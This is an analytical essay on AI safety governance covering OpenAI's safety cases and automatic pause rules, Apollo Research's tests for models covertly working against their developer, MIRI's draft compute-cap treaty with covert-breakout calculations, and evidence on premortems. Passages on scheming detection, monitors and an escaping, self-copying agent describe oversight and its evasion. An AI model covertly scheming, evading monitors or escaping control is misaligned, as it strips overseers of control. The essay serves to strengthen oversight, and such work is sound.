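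If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI's guidelines call for having a plan ready to pause every affected run at once. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. After a serious incident, the company would investigate the cause, tell affected outsiders quickly and publish its findings. The guidelines don't describe how a run would restart, though presumably the team would have to repair the case and get it approved again.

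The automatic pause tightens a rule from August. Under that rule, OpenAI said staff were "expected to pause the activity" if they couldn't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. Both rules make stopping the default. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring behind them added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

The vetoes could be a real improvement, because one reviewer's refusal is enough. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and it isn't clear whether a veto would bind the chief executive, who may accept remaining risk under the Preparedness Framework. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would extend the veto to the board and some technical staff so that it isn't concentrated at one level of management.

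The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of the finished model. By 18 November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to move from research to employee use, and from there to public release.

An early test of the proposal came in October. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, ending that part of its September pause, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The guidelines use a security flaw as their example of something that could invalidate a safety case, yet Singh reports no new pause. The flaws may have been minor, or OpenAI may have fixed them before they could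 affect a run. Without the safety cases, outsiders can't tell whether the runs depended on the systems with the flaws.

### Who looks for the defeaters

People who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so they are better at finding reasons for it than against it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed it was safe anyway, because Nimrods had flown for decades.

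Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that reviewers would focus on how the system could fail. Clymer and colleagues propose using both, with an independent group of experts writing the risk case, answering the developer over several rounds and arguing in person. They point to the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, where outside experts hold formal votes and discussions go on the public record unless they involve trade secrets. They also want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case, with regulators paying for some of it. This would be much more scrutiny than a single dissent by an OpenAI employee provides.

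OpenAI has brought in outside assessors to complement its safety cases. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes how six people from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will spend four months inside the company testing whether models could covertly work against it. They will examine four claims: that training didn't reward this behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim is specific enough that Apollo could find a counterexample.

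Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though, and Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms are decent, but the four months are a bigger problem, since OpenAI may have replaced the models Apollo tested by the time the reports come out.

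### Numbers and missing entries

Numbers can make a safety case look more certain than it is. In the FMEA table, a failure that could kill thousands might score 10 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 3 for being hard to notice. Multiplied together, these give 30, almost the same as the result for the person who sleeps through an alert. The severity scores only rank failures from mild to severe, so multiplying them treats a 10 as ten times as bad as a 1 when it could be a million times as bad.

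Probabilities avoid that mistake but can hide another. Say a developer calculates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and there is a 5% chance that its argument contains a serious error, in which case the true chance is 10%. (These numbers are invented too.) The overall risk is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%, six times the calculated figure. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, which the developer left out of its calculation. Reviewers should ask for a rough estimate of that possibility, much as the MIRI critics did for safety frameworks, before they spend time on whether some smaller risk is 0.1% or 0.2%.

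Failures that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with, since nobody can write a defeater for them. thezvi worries about OpenAI's reliance on lists, and doubts that following all of its guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also suggests treating a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up, which would give developers more chances to discover new kinds of failure before they cause damage. A rule that pauses a run whenever nobody can explain an alert also helps, because staff don't have to know what has gone wrong before they stop the run.

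In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that these weaknesses are too serious for safety cases to control the pace of AI development. Westover says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under great pressure to approve, and companies would continue dangerous development with the reviewers' approval. Companies would also have a reason to avoid tests in which their models might misbehave.

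Clymer and colleagues partly agree with Westover about the science, since they think the main arguments for trusting a capable model will probably need fundamental research advances. But a rule that forbids training without a convincing safety case should, taken literally, stop training when nobody can make one. Westover's objection is therefore a prediction that reviewers won't enforce the rule. That is plausible while the reviewers are executives of the company that wants to train the model, but less so if an outside body could refuse to allow the training.

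Westover also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a perfect judgement about whether a model is safe to deploy wouldn't prevent theft of the methods used to build it. This objection is weaker against OpenAI's proposal, which applies during training and includes security, than against a rule that only blocks releases. Westover would rather restrict development now, for example by banning companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime. A fixed delay is crude and would hold back safe models along with dangerous ones, but it would apply without anyone first having to settle whether a model is safe.

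## A draft treaty against superintelligence and the ways a treaty breaks down

Like the fixed delay that Westover prefers, a cap on computing power applies without anyone having to judge whether a particular model is dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, is a draft treaty built around such caps. Its fifteen articles are meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The researchers would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

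The United States and China would lead the coalition and press everyone else to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### What the draft forbids

No party could allow a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of what GPT-4 used, based on figures in MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Any run above 10²² would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list.

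Governments can check these limits because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. Under the draft, any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would track chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and reruns of declared work to confirm that the chips were running permitted models and not training forbidden ones. If they couldn't confirm this, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

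The draft also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient chips and ways of spreading a training run over many small sites. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. Each country would punish its own violators. The US and China could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track many of them.

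### How the agreement changes and ends

An Executive Council, initially made up of the US and China, would run the agreement by consensus. The agreement would have no end date, and a conference would review it every three years. The two council members could amend it together. Other countries could propose amendments but not vote on them. The agency could adjust technical limits unless either council member vetoed the change.

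A country could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

The council could respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, taking away hardware or calling for sanctions. It could also recommend the draft's "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI facilities. Any party could take these actions on its own with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. That party would have to exhaust milder measures first, except in an emergency, and publish the conditions under which it would stop. The council would then review whether the action was necessary and proportionate.

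This is far more than any company's safety framework contains, but the draft lacks some provisions. No article specifies when the halt would end. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, but leave the details open. The draft also has no rule for what happens if the US or China leaves, although the agreement could hardly continue as written, and no list of the countries that must ratify it before it takes effect.

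The drafters call their numbers best guesses. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book, they also admit that they aren't policymakers or well versed in international law.

### The failures its drafters expect

Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that the agreement would work on a technical level if governments adopted it then. They said it could still fail because advances in AI capabilities or methods could weaken the limits, and because the political will to adopt them didn't yet exist.

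The first condition may already be partly met. The draft mostly controls training because it assumes that running existing models isn't very dangerous. If a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments also have to control its everyday use, which is harder to monitor than training and much more intrusive to control. In August 2025 it wasn't obvious that any model could do this. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had crossed its threshold for dramatically faster AI research casts real doubt on the assumption that running existing models is fairly safe.

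The drafters expect leaders to find the political will to act once they understand the danger, perhaps after an alarming near miss. The break-in at Hugging Face led companies to pause for weeks, but that is a much smaller step than governments giving up more capable general models for decades.

Scher and colleagues also foresee that leaders might weigh the risk of a secret project succeeding against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The companies' competitor clauses rest on the same reasoning.

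*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes three alternatives to a coordinated halt, which might also follow if a halt collapsed. In one scenario, the US government races to build superintelligence first and uses it to control everyone else's AI. In another, private companies keep developing AI with little interference. In a third, the great powers keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher consider all three reckless. The sabotage scenario is the closest to a treaty, but it works only while each side can see what the other is building, which could take almost as much cooperation as a treaty does.

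Their preferred first step is an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology that would let governments halt AI development. Governments can support building it without agreeing on when to use it.

### Secret breakout

Breakout is a party's move, open or secret, from compliance to the activity that a treaty forbids. For a training run, the time it takes is

time = training compute ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

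where speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed a real run achieves. Say a government hides 1,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% utilisation. To reach the draft's limit it needs

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. Scher and colleagues get 11.7 days for 1,000 H100s, because they assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that runs about twice as fast. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $31 million, which is nothing to a large state.

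Reaching the limit isn't the same as building superintelligence, because the drafters deliberately set it low. Many existing models took more compute. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so the table below gives times for several amounts. The last column is for a government that openly takes over a monitored data centre on its own territory.

| Training compute | 1,000 hidden chips | 100,000 seized chips |
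|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 289 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 289 days |

If training methods become ten times as efficient, every time in the table moves down one row. A model that used to need 10²⁵ operations needs 10²⁴, and the hidden chips can produce it in 29 days instead of 289. Alternatively, the government can hide 100 chips instead of 1,000 and produce the same model in the same time as before.

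A cheating government would rather hide fewer chips, because small clusters are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres of 10,000 H100s or more from their size, heat and power lines. They are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 could be found, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. A thousand H100s draw about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, so a government could hide them inside an aluminium smelter, and the drafters therefore suggest inspecting smelters. They also rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers, who would get asylum for themselves and their families. Many chips are already unaccounted for, and the drafters estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025.

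Once someone raises a concern, the accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the council then orders a challenge inspection (a visit at short notice to a suspected site), the country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Those six days, plus the council's deliberations, fit comfortably inside a 29-day run if someone notices the run early. If a tenfold efficiency gain cuts the run to three days, it will finish before the explanation is due.

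The bigger problem is that the council orders inspections by consensus, and its only members at first are the US and China. Each country can veto an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it has broken the agreement. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Copying that rule would remove the veto over inspections. As the draft stands, a country whose request is blocked can still impose sanctions or act on its own intelligence, including by sabotage or force. The veto therefore removes one of the few ways to settle a suspicion peacefully.

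### When training outgrows the limits

Efficiency gains would also undermine the agreement if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over capabilities, the agency would have to lower the 16-chip limit at the same rate. After four years the limit would be

16 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 0.2

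or a fifth of one H100. MIRI puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so by then inspectors would have to monitor people's own machines. The drafters doubt that anyone could do this, and they don't think anyone should.

This is why the drafters want to restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. For the limit to take 20 years to fall that far, the ban would have to slow efficiency gains from 200% a year to only about 25%. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because the draft sets its limits below the level the drafters consider dangerous. If the real danger begins at a hundred times the limit, the world has about four more years at the present rate, but the drafters want a halt that could last for decades.

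Sudden advances are worse than steady ones, because the agency gets little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. A very different method might need so few chips that tracking chips would no longer help.

To notice such changes, the agency would test models trained under its supervision and check that developers used only approved techniques. If it found that the limits had become too loose, its director could tighten them immediately. But the emergency limits would lapse after 30 days unless both council members approved them, so a country that had just discovered the better method could refuse its approval. It would be safer to let the tighter limits stand until both countries agreed to loosen them. The drafters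 presumably wanted to stop a director from imposing needless restrictions, but either council member could still have the power to recall the director.

### An ambiguous signal

An agreement can also collapse even when everyone is obeying it. In their appendix on chip tracking, Scher and colleagues warn that the agreement could fail "due to suspicion of covert development" if the US and China can't verify each other's declarations.

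Most alarms would probably be false. Suppose, for illustration, that American intelligence monitors 1,000 Chinese sites large enough to hide a cluster, and that five of them do. Its sensors flag all five, along with 5% of the innocent sites. That makes about 55 alarms, only five of them real. The draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so inspecting all the flagged sites would take almost three years. Meanwhile, the US would see dozens of Chinese sites it couldn't explain, and China would face repeated accusations over factories.

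Barnett and Scher ask how an Off Switch should balance false alarms against missed dangers, but leave the question open. The right balance depends on how governments respond to an alarm. They can tolerate many false alarms if each leads only to a phone call and a visit, but very few if one might lead to an air strike.

Some features of the draft would create suspicion from the start. It requires countries to find and consolidate all their large clusters within 120 days, but the estimate in its appendix is two years for the smallest ones. By that estimate, an honest government would be in breach on day 121, which would give a pretext to any rival looking for one. The draft also allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive military and intelligence facilities. Few governments would sign without this exception, but those facilities are where a rival would most expect to find a secret project.

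The proposed remedies are sensible but limited. Neither country may interfere with the other's satellites, and the agency must share everything it learns with both. MIRI would start with smaller steps, including secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of large training runs, so that the two governments could practice explaining themselves before much depended on it. Giving small clusters a later date would also easily fix the problem with the consolidation deadline.

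It's much less clear that Protective Actions would calm anyone. Under the draft, parties should not treat a measured attack on their AI facilities as a provocation or retaliate against it. The draft lists precedents such as the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither target had nuclear weapons. The US and China both have them, and they are also the countries most able to break out of the treaty. Perhaps the threat would deter them anyway. But a government that was only fairly sure of a violation would have to choose between ignoring it and attacking a nuclear power.

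### Open withdrawal

A government could also announce that it was leaving, as treaties on dangerous weapons usually allow. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier proposal for AI, borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The MIRI draft takes its ground for withdrawal almost word for word from the same treaties, but changes what happens after a government invokes it.

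| Treaty | Notice | Must the country explain? | What it must give up on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Yes | Nothing specified |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | Yes | Nothing specified |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Yes | Nothing specified |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | No | Large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |

In all four, the departing country decides for itself whether extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The clause is therefore a weak failure condition, because nobody else can dispute that the circumstance it describes has arisen.

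North Korea used the withdrawal clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue the weapons the treaty forbade. It gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors demanded access to sites linked to undeclared plutonium, and suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council responded with sanctions, which didn't stop the programme.

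The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was much more orderly. That treaty, signed with the Soviet Union in 1972, restricted defences against nuclear missiles. In December 2001 the US gave six months' notice, saying it needed defences against terrorists and hostile states, and it left in June 2002. It didn't need to accuse Russia of cheating. Russia called the decision a mistake and, a day after the treaty ended, said it was no longer bound by START II, another arms agreement.

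The MIRI draft would require a country that withdrew, as North Korea did from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to surrender its chips before leaving, and it would remain liable to attack afterwards. A government that wanted to race would probably skip the 12 months' notice, which would give everyone else time to disable its data centres. If it seized 100,000 monitored chips instead, it could pass the 10²⁴ limit in seven hours. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and the factories that make them, which might increase the time needed for breakout to a decade or more, but decided against it to preserve the benefits of current AI. They also mention hardware that would stop working without regular permission from several countries. The draft doesn't include such hardware, but it would do more than a notice period to hinder open breakout, provided that the departing country couldn't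 get around it.

### Do exit terms help or hurt?

The best argument for a right to withdraw is that governments won't sign without one. The treaty has no end date, and its limits, which the drafters call guesses, apply to a technology that changes every few months. A state can leave a treaty whatever the text says, so a clause requiring notice at least gives the others some warning. MIRI presents orderly withdrawal as one of the alternatives to military conflict.

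On the other hand, an exit clause could make leaving seem acceptable and lead every country to prepare for it. If China could leave in a year, the US would want its engineers and plans ready, and China would see those preparations as an American plan to leave. Scher and colleagues want barriers to leaving because they fear that one departure could set off others.

Past treaties give some support to each side. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and in more than fifty years only North Korea has announced that it was leaving, so an exit clause doesn't necessarily lead members to leave. But an AI agreement that depends on two countries looks more like the bilateral treaties of the Cold War. The US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and later, citing Russian violations, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and both treaties then collapsed. Each had lasted about thirty years,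 which might be long enough for the research the drafters hope for. But the US abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after only three years, following a change of president, and Barnett and Scher write that a halt on AI would have to be stronger than that deal.

On balance, the right to leave seems worth including. If it doubled the chance that both governments signed, it would do net harm only if it more than halved the chance that they stayed. But the MIRI version would do little to reassure a government deciding whether to join, because a country that left lawfully would lose its AI chips, remain forbidden in practice to build advanced AI, and face attack if others thought it was trying. A country that merely found the limits too strict would have no good way to act on that view except by persuading both council members.

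The drafters could keep the harsh terms for countries that want to race and give the others a different way to withdraw. They could require a departing country to state its reasons, as the older treaties do, and have the council try to address them during the notice period. They could also schedule a vote on the agreement's future, with the agreement continuing unless the parties choose otherwise. This would avoid the danger of a fixed expiry date, which is that every country could prepare to start racing on that day. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent.

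## Whether imagining failure in advance improves plans

MIRI's drafters thought hard about how their treaty could break down, but they still let each of its two leading members block an inspection of its own sites. People can evidently foresee many failures and still leave a serious one in the plan. Since the 1980s, a few psychologists have tested whether imagining failure in advance helps on average.

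### How a premortem works

Most of the research concerns the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in a 2003 book. In his *Harvard Business Review* article *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) blames many failed projects on people keeping quiet about their doubts during planning.

In Klein's procedure, the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally consider impolitic to mention. Starting with the project manager, each person then reads out one new reason in turn until the list is complete. Afterwards, the manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a training sheet based on Klein's book, allows about an hour for the exercise.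 In its version, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a disaster so complete that the team members no longer speak to each other.

Saying in a planning meeting that a project might fail can sound disloyal, but once the leader has asked everyone to imagine that it has failed, explaining why is part of the exercise. Klein describes a man who sat silently through a long kickoff meeting for military planning software. In the premortem, he pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention.

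In another session, an executive imagined that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired. Safety pledges can also fail when a key supporter leaves. OpenAI's Superalignment team depended on Ilya Sutskever to win its arguments about compute, and the company disbanded it after he left.

These are the inventor's own stories, though, and in both of the sessions whose results he reports, the premortem worked.

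### Where the 30% comes from

Klein cites one paper, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. By his account, they found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Consultants and trainers have repeated this figure since.

Collins describes a more modest result in *The premortem*. People who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might occur. Mitchell and her colleagues didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, so they had no basis for the word "correctly". Someone who would normally think of ten reasons would think of thirteen, but if the extra three were far-fetched, they would have learned nothing new.

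Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* later changed the claim further, to a "30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", which would mean that people who do a premortem are usually wrong.

A longer list of risks is still useful, because a manager can cross out the silly entries in a few minutes but can't consider a risk that nobody mentioned.

Klein's exercise makes the failure certain and asks people to look back on it from a later date. The 30% figure comes from comparing certain events with merely possible ones, so it supports making the failure certain but doesn't show that looking back adds anything. Some experiments from the 1970s suggest that looking back may not matter much, because people found a possible outcome equally likely whether it was set in the past or the future. However, those experiments measured how likely the outcome seemed, not how many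 reasons people gave for it. A leader could probably say "assume this plan will fail, and tell me why" and get much the same list of reasons.

### Less confidence

The best-supported effect of a premortem is to make people less sure of the plan. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) reports an experiment in which 178 university students each used one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or listing only cons. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group.

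Confidence ratings can't show whether that recovery was justified. The students had good reason to regain confidence if their solutions were sound, but an hour spent listing problems and remedies may also leave people feeling that they have dealt with the problems.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence with 53 students and a different plan, in which a university gave everyone five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than students who imagined that it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem in a group rather than alone made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence against Klein's idea that the exercise frees people to speak, because the students had no boss to offend.

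The researchers also concluded that the method "led to better idea generation", but their results were ratings of confidence and understanding, which don't measure idea generation.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Suppose a team gives its plan an 80% chance of success, and a premortem lowers this to 65%. The new estimate is more accurate if the true chance is 60%, but less accurate if it is 85%. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who imagine or explain a hypothetical event come to think it more likely, so a premortem would probably reduce confidence in an excellent plan too. Since planners tend to be overconfident, the change probably helps, though a team that is usually too pessimistic might do better to skip the premortem.

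### Better plans and better results

Few researchers have checked whether the plans improve, and fewer still whether anything goes better afterwards.

The most convincing test of the plans themselves is an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or premortems. Each team then had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan and recommend changes to it. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics, who didn't know which method a team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility and the changes for creativity and usefulness.

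The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both counts and proposed more effective changes. They were also better at finding "black swan" risks, which were serious, hard to predict and missed by the people running the real project. This second result matters because it compares the teams' lists with something that actually went wrong. However, the study used only one scenario, and its 101 participants formed at most 25 teams.

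The closest thing to a test of whether premortems improve results is a field trial with 52 army cadets. They worked in teams on six timed exercises, half of them after a premortem and half after the standard military way of checking a plan. After a premortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less prone to fixation and took no longer. Two follow-up experiments compared the premortem with simply imagining the worst case. In one, with 72 people, the number of reasons or solutions people produced did not differ significantly. In the other, with 82, people produced more reasons with the premortem. Any structured way of thinking about disaster might therefore provide most of the benefit.

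Practitioners like premortems. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run facilities for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 of them from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. It reported that the technique had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks, but this is the judgment of people who use it.

Other results give less hope that premortems would improve safety commitments. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), ten teams held premortems early in a year-long project to build a computer game. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. A common worry was that the game was too complex, but few teams then simplified it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or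 solved anagrams. Premortems made them less confident but no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

Researchers have shown fairly well that premortems produce more reasons a plan might fail and lower confidence in it. In one good experiment, the reasons and the proposed changes were also better, but there is only a hint that outcomes improve. This evidence is enough to justify spending an hour on a premortem before publishing a policy meant to last for years, but too weak for a developer to cite having done one as evidence that the policy will hold.

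### Scenario scrutiny

A premortem produces a list of possible causes of failure, which a developer could use, for instance, to draft the defeaters in a safety case. It doesn't trace how one cause leads to another, or how other people would respond. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, recommends a method that does. The method is to write a plausible story in which a policy makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

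The second question helps identify plans that assume someone will cooperate for no reason. For example, someone proposing an AI treaty may forget that the countries signing it would otherwise be racing each other and will probably look for ways out of it.

The group's main example comes from writing its own scenario about what the US government should do. Its forecasters wanted the US and China to agree to pause before either country had an AI that outperformed the best human programmers. They then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying it, much of which didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and named the programme after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid vaccines quickly. This changed what they thought governments should do first.

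An arms control expert might have pointed out the gap in five minutes, but the forecasters, who think about AI for a living, say they noticed it only when they had to put the events in order.

AI Futures Project also tries the method on legal liability, which is meant to make developers more careful by letting victims sue them. In *AI 2027*, an American company is using an AI it isn't sure it can trust to make its research fifty times faster, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company may lose control of its AI if it carries on and will lose its lead if it stops, and the threat of a lawsuit solves neither problem. Supporters of liability can reply that they were worried about criminals misusing AI instead, which AI Futures Project accepts as a fair answer. The two sides would then at least know that they disagree about which future is likely.

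One reader objected that leaders don't reliably follow their country's interests, and gave American tariffs as an example. The forecasters accept that an actor in a scenario may behave irrationally, but say the writer should explain why.

A more basic weakness is that detailed stories are persuasive for the wrong reason. People tend to rate events as more likely if they can easily imagine them, and nothing is easier to imagine than a story one has just spent weeks writing. Yet every added detail makes the whole story less probable. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is

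0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

so a very good forecaster's best guess would still be wrong about nine times in ten. A policy tailored to that story could be useless in the others. AI Futures Project regards this kind of anchoring as perhaps the biggest risk of the method, and recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points and looking for policies that work in most of them.

No experiments seem to have compared policies that went through scenario scrutiny with policies that didn't. The case for scenario scrutiny rests on examples like the missing verification technology, and on the reasonable idea that a plan is probably in trouble if nobody can write a plausible story in which it succeeds. The forecasters claim little more than that. They compare a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid, which can expose a bad proposal but doesn't show that a good one deserves the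 contract.

### Plan A and less favourable worlds

The group's later Plan A describes how the US could negotiate an AI slowdown with China. In a summer 2026 debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader quoted the plan as beginning after "multiple 'Mythos moments'" have convinced the US government that the situation is spiralling out of control. (Mythos is the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed officials that spring.) The plan therefore starts after earlier policy has failed and the failure has created the political will to act.

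Some readers thought the plan then stopped imagining failure. One called it a work of fantasy because it presumes that the US makes only good decisions. Another wanted to know how the plan should change if AI stopped speeding up its own development, but thought it could probably be adapted. A third asked who would control the pace of AI from day to day, and what would stop that person from abusing the power. This reader suggested testing the plan by drawing its whole organisation chart and asking, for each post, what a con artist would hope to gain by getting the job and who would try to stop them.

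The first complaint is a little unfair, because Plan A recommends what the US government should do, and a recommendation has to describe someone following it. But it does point to a conflict between advocating a policy and testing it in the same scenario. A writer advocates a policy by having the main actors carry it out well, so the same story can't easily test the policy, which requires letting them carry it out badly.

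Another Astral Codex Ten reader, who doubts that superintelligence is coming, stated failure conditions for their own view. They promised to support some kind of international agreement if AI pushed economic growth above 10% a year, put more than 20% of people out of work, or produced a proven security threat far worse than Mythos. As an easy red line for AI that escapes control, they suggested an agent that breaks out and secretly copies itself onto other systems. The economic conditions would probably be met very late. If Plan A is right about the speed of change, governments that waited for 20% unemployment would have little time left to negotiate. Still, stating the thresholds lets people who disagree argue about specific numbers.

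A plan that depends on convincing a government needs a fallback in case the government isn't convinced. Redwood Research has set out separate plans for different amounts of political will. In the best case, there is a strong international agreement. In the next, only the US government helps. In the third, the leading company is willing to use its lead time for safety work. In the worst, the company isn't willing, and a small number of its staff have to do what they can.

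The pause commitments of 2023 had no such fallback. Anthropic's policy included no lesser measure to take if pausing alone came to look pointless. The company's 2026 policy comes closer. It has recommendations for the whole industry, which apply if there is strong agreement, and a duty for Anthropic to delay while it has a clear lead, which applies if only one company is willing. If Anthropic had published both in 2023, readers would have known how much its promise to pause depended on others.

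### A premortem on the pause promise of 2023

In a hypothetical meeting at Anthropic in September 2023, just before the company published its first policy, the leader announces that it is December 2026 and the promise to pause is gone. The leader then asks what went wrong.

The table includes only failures that someone had hinted at in writing in 2023.

| How the promise could fail | The hint in 2023 | What had happened by December 2026 |
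|---|---|---|
| Careless rivals race ahead | METR warned of it | Not yet, according to Anthropic's July 2026 policy, but the prospect was its main reason for dropping the promise |
| Voluntary rules never become strong law | METR called voluntary commitments insufficient | Mostly happened, though people dispute how much law would have been enough |
| The company rewrites the rule | METR asked developers to avoid rushed or opaque changes | Happened in February 2026 |
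| Nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the line | Anthropic left its higher levels largely undefined until it knew more | Happened with its tests of biological knowledge |
| The company can't afford to stop | Anthropic promised to plan its finances for a pause | It dropped the planning promise, and never had to pause under the old policy |
| The danger is one that nobody listed | OpenAI called its own list of risks "almost certainly not exhaustive" | Happened in July 2026, after the promise had gone |

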